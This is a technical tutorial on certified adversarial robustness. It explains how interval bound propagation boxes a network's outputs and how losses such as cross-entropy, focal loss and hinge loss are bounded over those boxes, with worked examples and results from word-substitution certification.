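# Certified bounds on adversarial loss from intervals on a network's outputs

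## The worst-case loss and the interval around a network's outputs

Research on certified robustness looks for proofs about how a neural network behaves when someone alters its input within a known limit. These proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes, often imperceptible to a person, that lead a network to misclassify them with high confidence. A defence that stops every attack its designers tried may still fail against a new one, so researchers look for a certificate that covers all permitted inputs.

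One way to obtain a certificate that takes little computation is to find, for each output of the network, a lower and an upper bound that hold for every permitted input. These intervals form a box in output space. Training lowers a loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, and the highest loss anywhere in the box is an upper bound on the loss an attacker can cause. A single evaluation finds that highest value for some losses, but gives only a loose bound, or none, for others.

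### The adversarial loss

Take a network f, an input x with label y, and a loss ℓ. The perturbation set X contains all the inputs the attacker may choose, usually every x′ that lies within ε of x in each coordinate. The adversarial loss is the highest loss over that set:

adversarial loss = max of ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in X

Training a robust network means making this number small on average over the data, so each training step has a maximisation inside a minimisation. Names vary between papers. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, call the maximum the worst-case loss and use "adversarial loss" for the smaller loss that a particular attack reaches. "Attacked loss" is a clearer name for the latter.

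An attack searches X for an input with high loss. A common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts somewhere in X, repeatedly steps in a direction that raises the loss, and moves back into X whenever a step leaves it. The input it ends on is in X, so the loss there, the attacked loss, is a lower bound on the maximum, and a better search may find a higher loss. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with a handwritten eight in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. With ε = 0.1, 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts failed to change the network's answer, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network answer two.

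A certificate requires an upper bound on the maximum loss, a number that the loss cannot exceed for any permitted input. Such a bound is called sound.

Computing the maximum itself would be better still, but De Palma and colleagues regard this as infeasible during training, because the activation functions make the problem non-concave and an uphill search can stop at a local maximum. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) study networks built from ReLUs (the function max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero). They ask whether, given linear constraints on the inputs and outputs, some permitted input leads to a permitted output. Whether an attacker can raise a wrong class's score above the correct one's is a question of this kind. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance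 in time polynomial in the network's size. They also repair flaws in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues and show that the problem remains hard even with one hidden layer and one output.

Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. A ReLU is active when its input is positive. Once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, only linear constraints remain, and linear programming settles the question quickly. But n undecided ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and the smallest of the three networks in Gowal and colleagues' main image experiments has about 8,300 hidden units. Using other activation functions does little to help. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports a proof that reachability within an error tolerance is NP-complete for any Lipschitz-continuous activation,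 meaning one whose steepness has a fixed limit.

The exact answer can still be computed in principle. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, translates ReLU networks into formulas of linear real arithmetic, for which a decision procedure exists. NP-completeness also describes only the worst case. Gowal and colleagues ran an exact solver on their test images after training, with a time limit of ten minutes per image. That is acceptable for a final audit but too slow for training, which needs a figure for every image many times.

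### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

Interval arithmetic, the alternative that needs less computation, is much older than neural networks. It replaces each number with a pair of bounds and computes with the pairs. In *A Lucid Interval*, Hayes (2003) finds its rules in a 1931 paper by Rosalind Cicely Young. Mieczyslaw Warmus, Teruo Sunaga and Ramon Moore later developed the idea independently. Moore's version, which dealt with the errors of machine computation, was the most influential.

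Each rule comes from asking which endpoints give the extreme results:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

Multiplying an interval by a constant scales both endpoints and, if the constant is negative, swaps them. Revol (2025), in *Introduction to Interval Arithmetic*, gives the field's fundamental theorem, which is that the computed interval always contains the exact result. Hayes points out that on a computer this holds only if the software rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

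The computed interval can still be far too wide. Let x lie in [0, 1] and compute x − x. The subtraction rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], although the answer is 0 for every x. The rule treats the two occurrences of x as different numbers, so it allows the first to be 0 while the second is 1. This is the dependency problem, and it makes the bound depend on how the formula is written. Revol evaluates x² − x + 1 for x in [−2, 1] in three equivalent forms. The original form gives [0, 7], and x(x − 1) + 1 gives [−2, 7]. Only (x − ½)² + ¾, where x occurs once, gives the true range, [¾, 7].

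A rewriting that avoids overestimation is not always available. Finding the exact range of a polynomial in several variables over a box is NP-hard, so a fast method must overestimate some ranges.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies these rules to a network one layer at a time. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places IBP at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for training certifiable networks, so it is still in use eight years after Gowal and colleagues' paper.

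The computation starts from the perturbation set, which is already a box, with each input coordinate within ε of its original value. Most networks alternate two kinds of layer.

An affine layer computes Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. Describe the incoming box by its centre μ and its radius r, half the width of the interval in each coordinate. The outgoing box has

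new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W|r

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. To see why, write each incoming coordinate as μⱼ + tⱼ, with tⱼ between −rⱼ and rⱼ. Output i then equals its value at the centre plus the sum of the terms Wᵢⱼtⱼ. That sum is largest when every tⱼ has size rⱼ and the same sign as Wᵢⱼ, and it then comes to the sum of |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. For each output taken alone, the rule therefore gives the exact range over the incoming box.

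For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, the output bounds are the function's values at the lower and upper input bounds. If a function is not monotonic, its values at the endpoints can give the wrong interval. Hayes gives the example of the sine between 30° and 150°, which equals 0.5 at both ends and 1 in the middle, so the endpoints alone would give the false interval [0.5, 0.5]. The same issue arises in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, whose activation functions are learned splines, so *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a robustness benchmark for such networks, needs a lower and an upper bound for each spline over its input interval.

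An affine layer takes two matrix multiplications with centres and radii, instead of four with endpoints, and Gowal and colleagues say the whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Each layer's box contains everything that layer can produce from the box before it, so the output box contains every output the attacker can cause. *TorchLean* (2026), a project that formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, calls this an "infinite-to-finite" reduction, in which a claim about infinitely many inputs follows from a finite list of inequalities between computed bounds.

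### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and three outputs:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

z1 = 2h1 − h2, z2 = h1 + h2, z3 = h2

The original input is (0.5, 0.5), which gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 and hence the clean outputs (2, 1, 0). With ε = 0.1 each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The IBP rules then give these intervals, next to the ranges that the quantities can really take:

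| Quantity | Centre | Radius | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| x1 − x2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | [−0.2, 0.2] | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| h1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| h2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | [0, 0.2] | [0, 0.2] |
| z1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | [1.4, 2.4] | [1.6, 2.4] |
| z2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | [0.8, 1.4] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| z3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | [0, 0.2] | [0, 0.2] |

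The centre for z1, for instance, is 2 × 1.0 − 0.1 = 1.9, and the radius is 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The output box is [1.4, 2.4] × [0.8, 1.4] × [0, 0.2].

The input to h1 is always positive, so only the ReLU at h2 is undecided, and we can find the true range of z1 from two cases. If x1 is at least x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and z1 = x1 + 3x2. If x1 is smaller than x2, then h2 = 0 and z1 = 2x1 + 2x2. Both expressions for z1 increase with x1 and x2, so z1 has a minimum of 1.6 at (0.4, 0.4) and a maximum of 2.4 at (0.6, 0.6).

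The output box goes down to z1 = 1.4 because IBP does not account for h1 and h2 depending on the same inputs. A value of 1.4 requires h1 = 0.8, which needs x1 = 0.4, and h2 = 0.2, which needs x1 = 0.6. This is the same problem as in x − x, spread over two layers. Increasing x1 raises z1 through h1 and lowers it through h2, but IBP bounds the last layer as if h1 and h2 could vary independently. The upper end of z2 is unreachable for the same reason, except that the two hidden units need different values of x2.

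The lost relation is easy to write down. For any permitted input,

0.8 + h2 ≤ h1 ≤ 1.2 − h2

so the reachable pairs (h1, h2) fill a triangle with corners (0.8, 0), (1.2, 0) and (1.0, 0.2). IBP replaces the triangle by the rectangle around it, which has twice the area. Every interval in the hidden layer is exact, and the error appears only when the next layer combines them.

The same happens in an example network from Bollig, which uses three ReLUs to compute the larger of two numbers. If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the larger one does too, but the IBP rules give the interval [0, 2] for the output.

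*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares the IBP box with the smallest box that contains all reachable outputs. For a network of two matrices with no activation function between them, the smallest box has a radius of |W₂W₁| times the input radius, and the IBP box has a radius of |W₂||W₁| times the input radius. The IBP box can be larger because taking absolute values before multiplying prevents terms of opposite sign from cancelling. In one of the paper's small ReLU examples, the wrong class's score stays at least 0.3 below the correct class's for every permitted input, but IBP cannot certify this because its bound allows the wrong class's score to be up to 0.6 higher.

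Even the smallest box contains outputs that no input produces. In the running network, this box is [1.6, 2.4] × [0.8, 1.2] × [0, 0.2], which includes points with z1 = 1.6 and z2 = 1.2. But z1 reaches 1.6 only at the input (0.4, 0.4), where z2 is 0.8. Revol lists this as a separate source of overestimation, called the wrapping effect, which occurs because a box with sides parallel to the axes fits poorly around a set that lies at an angle to them.

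### The corner rule

With the output box in hand, the remaining task is to find the highest loss in it. A large family of losses makes this trivial. A loss is coordinatewise monotone if, in each output separately, it only rises or only falls, whatever the other outputs are. (A loss that ignores some output counts as monotone in it.) For such a loss the highest value lies at a corner of the box, a point where every output is at its lower or upper bound, and one can name the corner in advance:

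Let output i lie between lᵢ and uᵢ. The highest loss in the box formed by these intervals is ℓ(z*), where z*ᵢ = uᵢ if the loss never falls as output i increases, and z*ᵢ = lᵢ otherwise.

For the proof, start from any point z in the box and replace its coordinates by those of z* one at a time. Each replacement moves one output in the direction in which the loss does not fall. Because that direction is the same whatever the other outputs are, it does not matter which coordinates have already moved, and no replacement lowers the loss. After the last one the point is z*, so ℓ(z) ≤ ℓ(z*). Since z* itself belongs to the box, the box contains a point that attains the bound. ∎

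The bound is thus exact over the box, and any gap between it and the true worst-case loss comes from the box itself. It also takes little compute, because the rule needs the loss at only one corner of the box, which has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners for a classifier with ten classes. De Palma and colleagues assume that the loss increases with every output except the correct class's. If the loss also decreases with the correct class's output, the corner is the point known as the worst-case logits.

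The condition "whatever the other outputs are" matters because the direction in which the loss changes with one output can depend on another output. For example, the loss (z1 − 2)(z2 − 1) rises with z2 when z1 is above 2 and falls with z2 when z1 is below 2, and the running box contains both cases. The highest value still lies at a corner, because the loss is linear in each output when the other is fixed, but a rule based on directions can't identify which corner, so one has to compare them. The loss is 0.12 at z1 = 1.4, z2 = 0.8, and reaches its maximum of 0.16 at z1 = 2.4, z2 = 1.4.

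The attack, the true maximum and the box now fall into a chain:

attacked loss ≤ adversarial loss ≤ maximum over the output box

The left inequality holds because the attack ends on one permitted input among many. The right inequality holds because the box contains every output that a permitted input can produce. In the running network, let the loss be 2 − z1, the amount by which the first output has dropped from its clean value. Suppose a poor attack stops at the input (0.6, 0.4), where z1 is 1.8 and the loss is 0.2. The adversarial loss is 0.4, at (0.4, 0.4). The loss falls as z1 rises, so the corner rule sets z1 to its lower bound of 1.4 and gives an upper bound of 0.6 on the loss. For a large network, the adversarial loss is usually unknown, and a wide gap between the attacked loss and the upper bound may mean a weak attack, a loose box or both.

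Many losses that are not coordinatewise monotone can still be bounded with a monotone split, which writes the loss as the sum of one part that never decreases as the outputs increase and one that never increases. Evaluating the first part at the outputs' upper bounds and the second at their lower bounds gives a sound upper bound on the loss over the whole box. The split is a simple case of what control theorists call a decomposition function.

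The affine layer rule is also an instance of this split when written with endpoints, as in *KAN-Robust-Bench*. For the upper bound, positive weights take the upper endpoints of their inputs and negative weights take the lower ones. The split loses no precision here because each input has a single weight in each sum and so appears in only one of the two parts. The dependency problem returns when a variable appears in both parts. For example, x − x splits into x and −x, and on [0, 1] the split gives an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1, although the function is zero everywhere.

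## Cross-entropy with one correct class

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for training a classifier. It depends on the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Logits can be any real numbers, so the softmax function first turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If y is the correct class, the loss is −log p_y. It is close to 0 when p_y is close to 1, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. Substituting the softmax for p_y gives

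loss = log Σ_j exp(z_j − z_y)

The sum runs over all classes, and its term for j = y is exp(0) = 1, so *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* gives the loss in the equivalent form log(1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_y)), with the sum over the wrong classes only. Each wrong class's logit appears in one term of this sum with a plus sign, so raising it raises the loss. The correct class's logit appears in every term with a minus sign, so raising it lowers the loss.

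### Monotonicity and the worst-case logits

The partial derivatives confirm this. Differentiating the logarithm with respect to a wrong class's logit z_k leaves exp(z_k − z_y) divided by the whole sum, which is p_k. For the correct class, every wrong class contributes its own probability with a minus sign, and these add up to p_y − 1:

∂loss/∂z_k = p_k for every wrong class k

∂loss/∂z_y = p_y − 1

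Softmax probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the derivative of cross-entropy is always negative with respect to the correct class's logit and always positive with respect to every other logit. At the running network's clean output, (2, 1, 0), the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If class 1 is correct, the derivatives are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. Their sizes vary across the output box but their signs do not, so cross-entropy is coordinatewise monotone and the corner rule applies. The loss is highest at the worst-case logits, where the correct class is at its lower bound and every other class is at its upper bound. Evaluating the loss there gives an exact bound over the box.

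The three derivatives add up to zero because cross-entropy is translation-invariant, meaning that adding the same number to every logit leaves it unchanged. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, uses this property in place of a condition on the correct class. This is enough because lowering the correct logit has the same effect on the loss as raising all the others by the same amount. If we lower z_y by t and then add t to every logit, the second step doesn't change the loss, but it returns z_y to its original value and leaves every wrong logit higher by t.

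Gowal and colleagues describe the same corner through score differences, each of which is a wrong class's logit minus the correct class's. The worst-case logits maximize every score difference over the box at once, so the same point is worst for every wrong class. Gowal and colleagues trained on the cross-entropy at this corner in 2018. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) kept that term and added a penalty on the width of the boxes in the hidden layers. The 2026 distillation method still uses the cross-entropy at this corner as one of its two terms.

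### The running network with class 1 correct

The clean outputs (2, 1, 0) give a loss of log(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 0.408.

For the true adversarial loss, write the score differences in terms of the hidden units: z2 − z1 = 2h2 − h1 and z3 − z1 = 2h2 − 2h1. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear expressions is convex, and a convex function on a triangle is highest at one of the triangle's corners. So it is enough to check the three corners of the region that (h1, h2) can reach:

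| Input | (h1, h2) | Outputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | (0.8, 0) | (1.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.502 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | (1.2, 0) | (2.4, 1.2, 0) | 0.331 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (1.0, 0.2) | (1.8, 1.2, 0.2) | 0.560 |

The adversarial loss is 0.560, at the input (0.6, 0.4). The correct class has a lower logit at (0.4, 0.4), but the logit of class 2 drops by more there, so the loss is lower.

The worst-case logits are (1.4, 1.4, 0.2), where the loss is log(1 + e⁰ + e⁻¹·²) = 0.833. This exceeds the adversarial loss by 0.273, and the excess comes entirely from the box. About two thirds of it arises because the IBP box is larger than necessary. The smallest box around the reachable outputs has its worst corner at (1.6, 1.2, 0.2), where the loss is 0.651. The rest of the excess comes from using a box at all. Bounding the score differences directly, instead of each logit separately, can remove part of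 the excess.

A bound below log 2 ≈ 0.693 would also have certified the class. The exponentials of the score differences would then add up to less than 1, so every difference would have to be negative. The bound of 0.833 is too large to certify the class, and classes 1 and 2 do tie at the worst corner.

The opposite corner, with the correct class at its upper bound and the others at their lower bounds, gives the lowest loss in the box. Here that corner is (2.4, 0.8, 0), and its loss is 0.257, compared with a true minimum of 0.331. This lower bound adds little to an analysis of an attack, because the clean loss is also a lower bound on the adversarial loss and is at least as high. It is useful when a later computation needs the whole range of the loss, as in certifying the training process itself.

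### Two classes and one logit

With two classes, a network often has a single output z, and the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) gives the probability of class 1. The box is then an interval. The loss is log(1 + exp(−z)) if the label is 1 and log(1 + exp(z)) if the label is 0. The first falls as z rises and the second rises with z, so the loss is highest at the lower end of the interval for label 1 and at the upper end for label 0. For z between 1.4 and 2.4, the highest loss is 0.220 with label 1 and 2.487 with label 0.

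The two loss bounds are easy to swap. The formula in the main text of *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) always takes the lower loss bound from the lower logit and the upper loss bound from the upper logit. For label 1 this reverses the bounds, and in the example it would give a lower bound of 0.220 and an upper bound of 0.087. The appendix has the correct rule, which evaluates the loss at both ends of the logit interval and takes the smaller value as the lower bound and the larger as the upper bound.

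### Tight and term-by-term bounds on the softmax

A more common mistake affects classifiers with several logits. To find the lowest possible p_y, it seems natural to divide the smallest numerator by the largest denominator. In the running network this gives

exp(1.4) / (exp(2.4) + exp(1.4) + exp(0.2)) = 0.249

and hence a loss of 1.391. The bound is sound, but no point of the box attains it, because z1 is 1.4 in the numerator and 2.4 in the denominator.

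This is the x − x problem again. Dividing numerator and denominator by exp(z1) turns the first term of the sum into exp(z1 − z1), which is always 1. The term-by-term bound replaces it with exp(2.4 − 1.4) = 2.718, so the loss bound can never fall below the width of the correct class's interval, which is 1.0 here. Even if a network separated the classes by a margin so large that the true worst-case loss was almost zero, the bound would still be at least 1.0. For the lower bound on the loss, dividing the largest numerator by the smallest denominator gives a probability of 1.514 and a negative loss, which are both impossible.

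Lorenz and colleagues give tight bounds instead. Let class c have a logit between l_c and u_c, and likewise for the others. Then log p_c lies between

l_c − log(exp(l_c) + Σ_{i≠c} exp(u_i))

and

u_c − log(exp(u_c) + Σ_{i≠c} exp(l_i))

Each line uses the same endpoint of z_c wherever z_c appears. The proof treats one logit at a time. With the other logits fixed, p_c has the form 1 − b/(b + exp(z_c)) for some positive b, so it rises with z_c. As a function of another logit z_i, p_c has the form a/(exp(z_i) + d) for some positive a and d, so it falls as z_i rises. The logarithm is increasing, so log p_c rises and falls with p_c. In the running network, the tight bounds on p_1 are 0.435 and 0.774, and −log 0.435 is the earlier value of 0.833.

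*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same bounds by rewriting the softmax as 1/(1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_j − z_i)) before substituting any endpoints. The logit z_i occurs several times, but increasing it in any term raises the probability, so the same endpoint is used in every term. With a single correct class, bounding p_y first and then taking the logarithm therefore gives equally tight bounds. This no longer holds when the label is spread over several classes, because several probabilities enter the loss and their worst cases occur at different combinations of logit endpoints.

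### Overflow

An exact formula can still fail in 32-bit arithmetic. Lorenz and colleagues note that exp(z) overflows to infinity for z above 88 and becomes 0 for z below −104. Ordinary training has this problem too, but interval bounds make it worse because the lower and upper bounds can be far apart even when the logits are moderate.

Suppose the correct logit has a lower bound of −60 and the only wrong logit has an upper bound of 50. The exact loss bound is 110 to many decimal places. In single precision, however, exp(50 − (−60)) overflows, and computing the softmax first gives p_y = 0 and an infinite loss. The standard remedy is to subtract the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials. This does not change the softmax, and it keeps every exponent at or below zero. Here, subtracting 50 gives a log-probability of −110 − log(exp(−110) + 1), which a computer correctly evaluates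 as −110.

The lower and upper bounds on log p_c use different endpoints, so each needs its own offset. Let z_c lie between −60 and −55 and the other logit between −70 and 50. The lower bound uses −60 and 50, so its offset should be 50. The upper bound uses −55 and −70. With an offset of 50, both of its exponentials would round to 0, leaving 0 divided by 0. An offset of −55 gives the correct bound, which is almost exactly 0. Lorenz and colleagues therefore set each offset to the maximum of the endpoints in its formula.

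Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, also address a loss of accuracy that can occur when a program computes the upper bound for all classes at once. An efficient program sums exp(l_j) over all classes once and then, for each class c, replaces exp(l_c) with exp(u_c). This involves subtracting exp(l_c) from exp(u_c), which destroys accuracy when the two are nearly equal. They rewrite the logarithm of the difference as u_c + log(1 − exp(l_c − u_c)) and evaluate it with one of two standard library functions, depending on whether the interval is wider than log 2.

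### Other losses that depend only on the correct class's probability

The argument for cross-entropy relies only on the logarithm being monotonic, so it also holds for any loss g(p_y) where g is non-increasing. Such a loss is highest where p_y is lowest, which is at the worst-case logits. The same corner therefore gives an exact bound over the box.

Focal loss is an example. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* introduced it for detectors that examine very many candidate regions of an image, most of them easy, whose small losses together overwhelm the rest. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) defines it as

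focal loss = −(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y

with γ ≥ 0. At γ = 0 it is cross-entropy. Larger values shrink the loss on examples that the network already classifies well, and γ = 2 worked best in the paper's experiments. Both factors, (1 − p_y)^γ and −log p_y, are non-negative and never rise as p_y increases, so their product never rises either. Bounding the factors separately would do no harm in this case, because both are largest at the same corner. The paper's preferred variant multiplies the loss by a positive weight that depends on the class, and this does not move the corner.

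The absolute error on the correct class's probability, 1 − p_y, is simpler still. The absolute errors over all classes sum to twice this amount, because the wrong classes' probabilities also sum to 1 − p_y.

| Loss | Clean | Adversarial | Bound over the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.408 | 0.560 | 0.833 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.266 |
| 1 − p_y | 0.335 | 0.429 | 0.565 |

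In every row, the adversarial column gives the loss at the input (0.6, 0.4), because that input minimises p_1. For the same box, the bound is about one and a half times the adversarial loss for cross-entropy and more than two and a half times for focal loss. Focal loss shrinks small losses most, which increases the ratio between a moderate loss and a larger one.

### A discrete attacker: word substitutions

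The loss step does not depend on how the output box was computed. Jia and colleagues studied an attacker who makes discrete edits to text, and they could leave the loss step unchanged.

Their attacker may replace every word of a text with a similar one, chosen from up to eight nearest neighbours in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart. At test time, a language model also rules out replacements that make the text much less probable. The median film review in the IMDB dataset has 10³¹ permitted versions, and the maximum is 10²⁷¹, which is too many to check one by one. Treating all interchangeable words as the same word would give an immediate guarantee, but it would lose too much information, because chains of neighbours would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into a single class that contains "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

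Jia and colleagues instead put a box around the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. At each position in the text, the box spans the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate among the permitted words. It contains every permitted choice but also infinitely many points that correspond to no word, so the bound is still sound but somewhat looser. Standard interval bounds then pass through the network, with added rules for products and for softmax layers inside the network. The loss is a sigmoid loss for the reviews, which are positive or negative, and a softmax loss for the second task, SNLI, which asks whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. In SNLI, the attacker may change only the second sentence.

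Certified accuracy depended heavily on how well the box fit the words. Boxes fit standard pre-trained vectors badly, so the network learns a transformation of them, and the box goes around the transformed vectors. Without the transformation, or with the box drawn before it, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the reviews, hardly better than guessing between two classes. Training on the bound made the boxes narrower than with the original vectors for 78.2% of the words with neighbours, compared with 54.5% for normal training.

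The experiments compared three training methods: normal training, data augmentation with four random rewrites of each example, and training on a weighted sum of the clean loss and its upper bound. A genetic algorithm then attacked the networks, keeping 60 rewrites of a text at a time and recombining them over 40 rounds. Accuracy under this attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit. The table lists accuracy under attack, then certified accuracy, in per cent, for 1,000 test reviews from IMDB and all 9,824 test examples from SNLI.

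| Network and task | Normal training | Data augmentation | Training on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, IMDB | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| Convolutional, IMDB | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| Bag of words, SNLI | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| Attention, SNLI | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

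The true robust accuracy on these reviews must lie between 74.2% and 75.0% for the convolutional network trained on the bound, but could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2% for the one trained with augmentation. On SNLI, networks trained with augmentation came within a few points of the bound-trained networks under attack, so the main advantage of training on the bound there is that more of the robust accuracy can be proved. The LSTM, which reads a text word by word, did worst of the three on the reviews. Jia and colleagues suggest that the bounds get looser along its long chain of computations.

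Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered text, from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on reviews and from 83% to 79% for the bag-of-words network on SNLI. The robust convolutional network reached only 86% on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Each epoch took two to four times as long as in normal training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

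The certificate covers only the listed substitutions. Jia and colleagues also deleted words from the reviews if they were outside the vocabulary for which substitutes existed. Otherwise, a network could have reached a high certified accuracy by relying on words the attacker could not change, without being robust in any useful sense.

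## Hinge loss, zero-one error and bounds on score differences

Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the score differences, so an analysis can bound each difference directly instead of bounding the logits separately. This also works for the multiclass hinge loss and for zero-one error, which is 1 for a misclassified input and 0 otherwise. For the network in the running example, bounding the differences directly lowers the cross-entropy bound from 0.833 to 0.679. It also proves that class 1 has the highest score for every permitted input, whereas the output box did not rule out a tie with class 2.

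### Losses that depend only on the score differences

Let y be the correct class, and let d_k = z_k − z_y be the score difference of a wrong class k. A translation-invariant loss does not change if we subtract z_y from every logit. This leaves 0 in the correct class's position and d_k in the position of each wrong class k, so the loss depends only on these differences.

For bounds on the differences to give a bound on the loss, the loss must also never fall when a difference rises. Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, state the two requirements as formal assumptions:

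Translation invariance: ℓ(z, y) = ℓ(z − c·1, y) for every number c, where 1 is the vector of ones.

Monotonicity: if z_k − z_y ≤ z′_k − z′_y for every class k, then ℓ(z, y) ≤ ℓ(z′, y).

The monotonicity assumption already implies translation invariance. The vectors z and z − c·1 have the same differences, so the assumption applies in both directions and their losses are equal. Translation invariance is still worth checking separately, because it is easy to test and many losses fail it.

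Three common classification losses satisfy both assumptions, as we can see by writing them in terms of the differences:

cross-entropy = log(1 + Σ exp(d_k))

multiclass hinge = max(0, 1 + max d_k)

zero-one error = 1 if max d_k ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

The sum and the inner maxima run over the wrong classes. The losses depend on the logits only through the differences d_k, so they are translation invariant. They are also monotone, because exponentials, logarithms, sums, maxima and the step from 0 to 1 never decrease when their inputs increase. The hinge loss is zero only if the correct class leads every other class by at least 1, and zero-one error as defined here counts a tie as a mistake. A variant of the hinge loss sums max(0, 1 + d_k) over all wrong classes, and it is translation invariant and monotone for the same reasons.

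Bounds on score differences are not enough to bound squared error on the raw outputs, as Bertsimas and colleagues note. The same is true of some coordinatewise monotone losses. For example, adding 5 to every logit lowers the loss 2 − z1 from the first section by 5 but leaves every difference unchanged. The corner rule can still bound this loss.

### Wong and Kolter's theorem

Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, proved the general result as their Theorem 2. They obtain their bounds on the differences from a particular relaxation of the network, but the argument works for any sound bounds:

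Suppose the loss ℓ is translation-invariant and nondecreasing in each wrong class's logit. For each wrong class k, let D_k be an upper bound on z_k − z_y over all permitted inputs, and let D_y = 0. Then the adversarial loss is at most ℓ(D, y).

For the proof, take any permitted input and its logits z. Subtracting z_y from every logit leaves the loss unchanged. Every wrong class k now has the entry z_k − z_y, which is at most D_k, and raising it to D_k cannot lower the loss. The correct class's entry is 0 before and after. The loss at this input is therefore at most ℓ(D, y), and since the input was arbitrary, the same holds for the worst one. ∎

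Wong and Kolter call the loss "monotonic" in their theorem without defining the term, and only the proof in their appendix makes the meaning clear. That proof also has the matrix I − e_y1ᵀ where the subtraction needs I − 1e_yᵀ. Lemma 1 of Bertsimas and colleagues has the same proof, with each D_k equal to the exact maximum of its difference.

Even with the exact maximum of each score difference, the bound on cross-entropy can be too high, because two wrong classes may reach their maxima at different inputs. If d_2 = −1 + t and d_3 = −1 − t, and the attacker chooses t between −0.5 and 0.5, each difference has a maximum of −0.5, and the theorem gives a bound of log(1 + 2e⁻⁰·⁵) = 0.794. But raising one difference lowers the other, so the adversarial loss is only log(1 + e⁻⁰·⁵ + e⁻¹·⁵) = 0.604.

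The hinge loss max(0, 1 + max d_k) does not have this problem because it depends only on the largest difference, so the attacker needs to maximize the difference for only one wrong class. In the example, its bound is 0.5, which the attacker reaches at either end of the range of t. Zero-one error also depends only on the largest difference, so for both losses, exact maxima of the differences give the exact adversarial loss.

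### Merging the last layer with the subtraction

The output box already gives a bound on each difference, namely the wrong class's upper bound minus the correct class's lower bound. Gowal and colleagues get a tighter bound by leaving out the last layer's interval step, which they call eliding the layer. The last layer of a classifier is normally affine, z = Wh + b, where h is the vector of hidden units before it. Writing W_k for row k of W, we have

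z_k − z_y = (W_k − W_y)·h + b_k − b_y

This is a single affine function of h. If h has centre μ and radius r, the rule for affine layers gives the upper bound

D_k = (W_k − W_y)·μ + b_k − b_y + Σ_j |W_kj − W_yj| r_j

The output box gives the same formula with |W_kj| + |W_yj| in place of |W_kj − W_yj|. If the two weights have opposite signs, or either is zero, the expressions are equal and merging gains nothing. If they have the same sign, merging lowers the bound by twice the smaller of their absolute values, times r_j. A hidden unit that raises both logits changes their difference by less than the sum of the two changes, but the output box bounds each logit separately, so the resulting bound uses the full sum.

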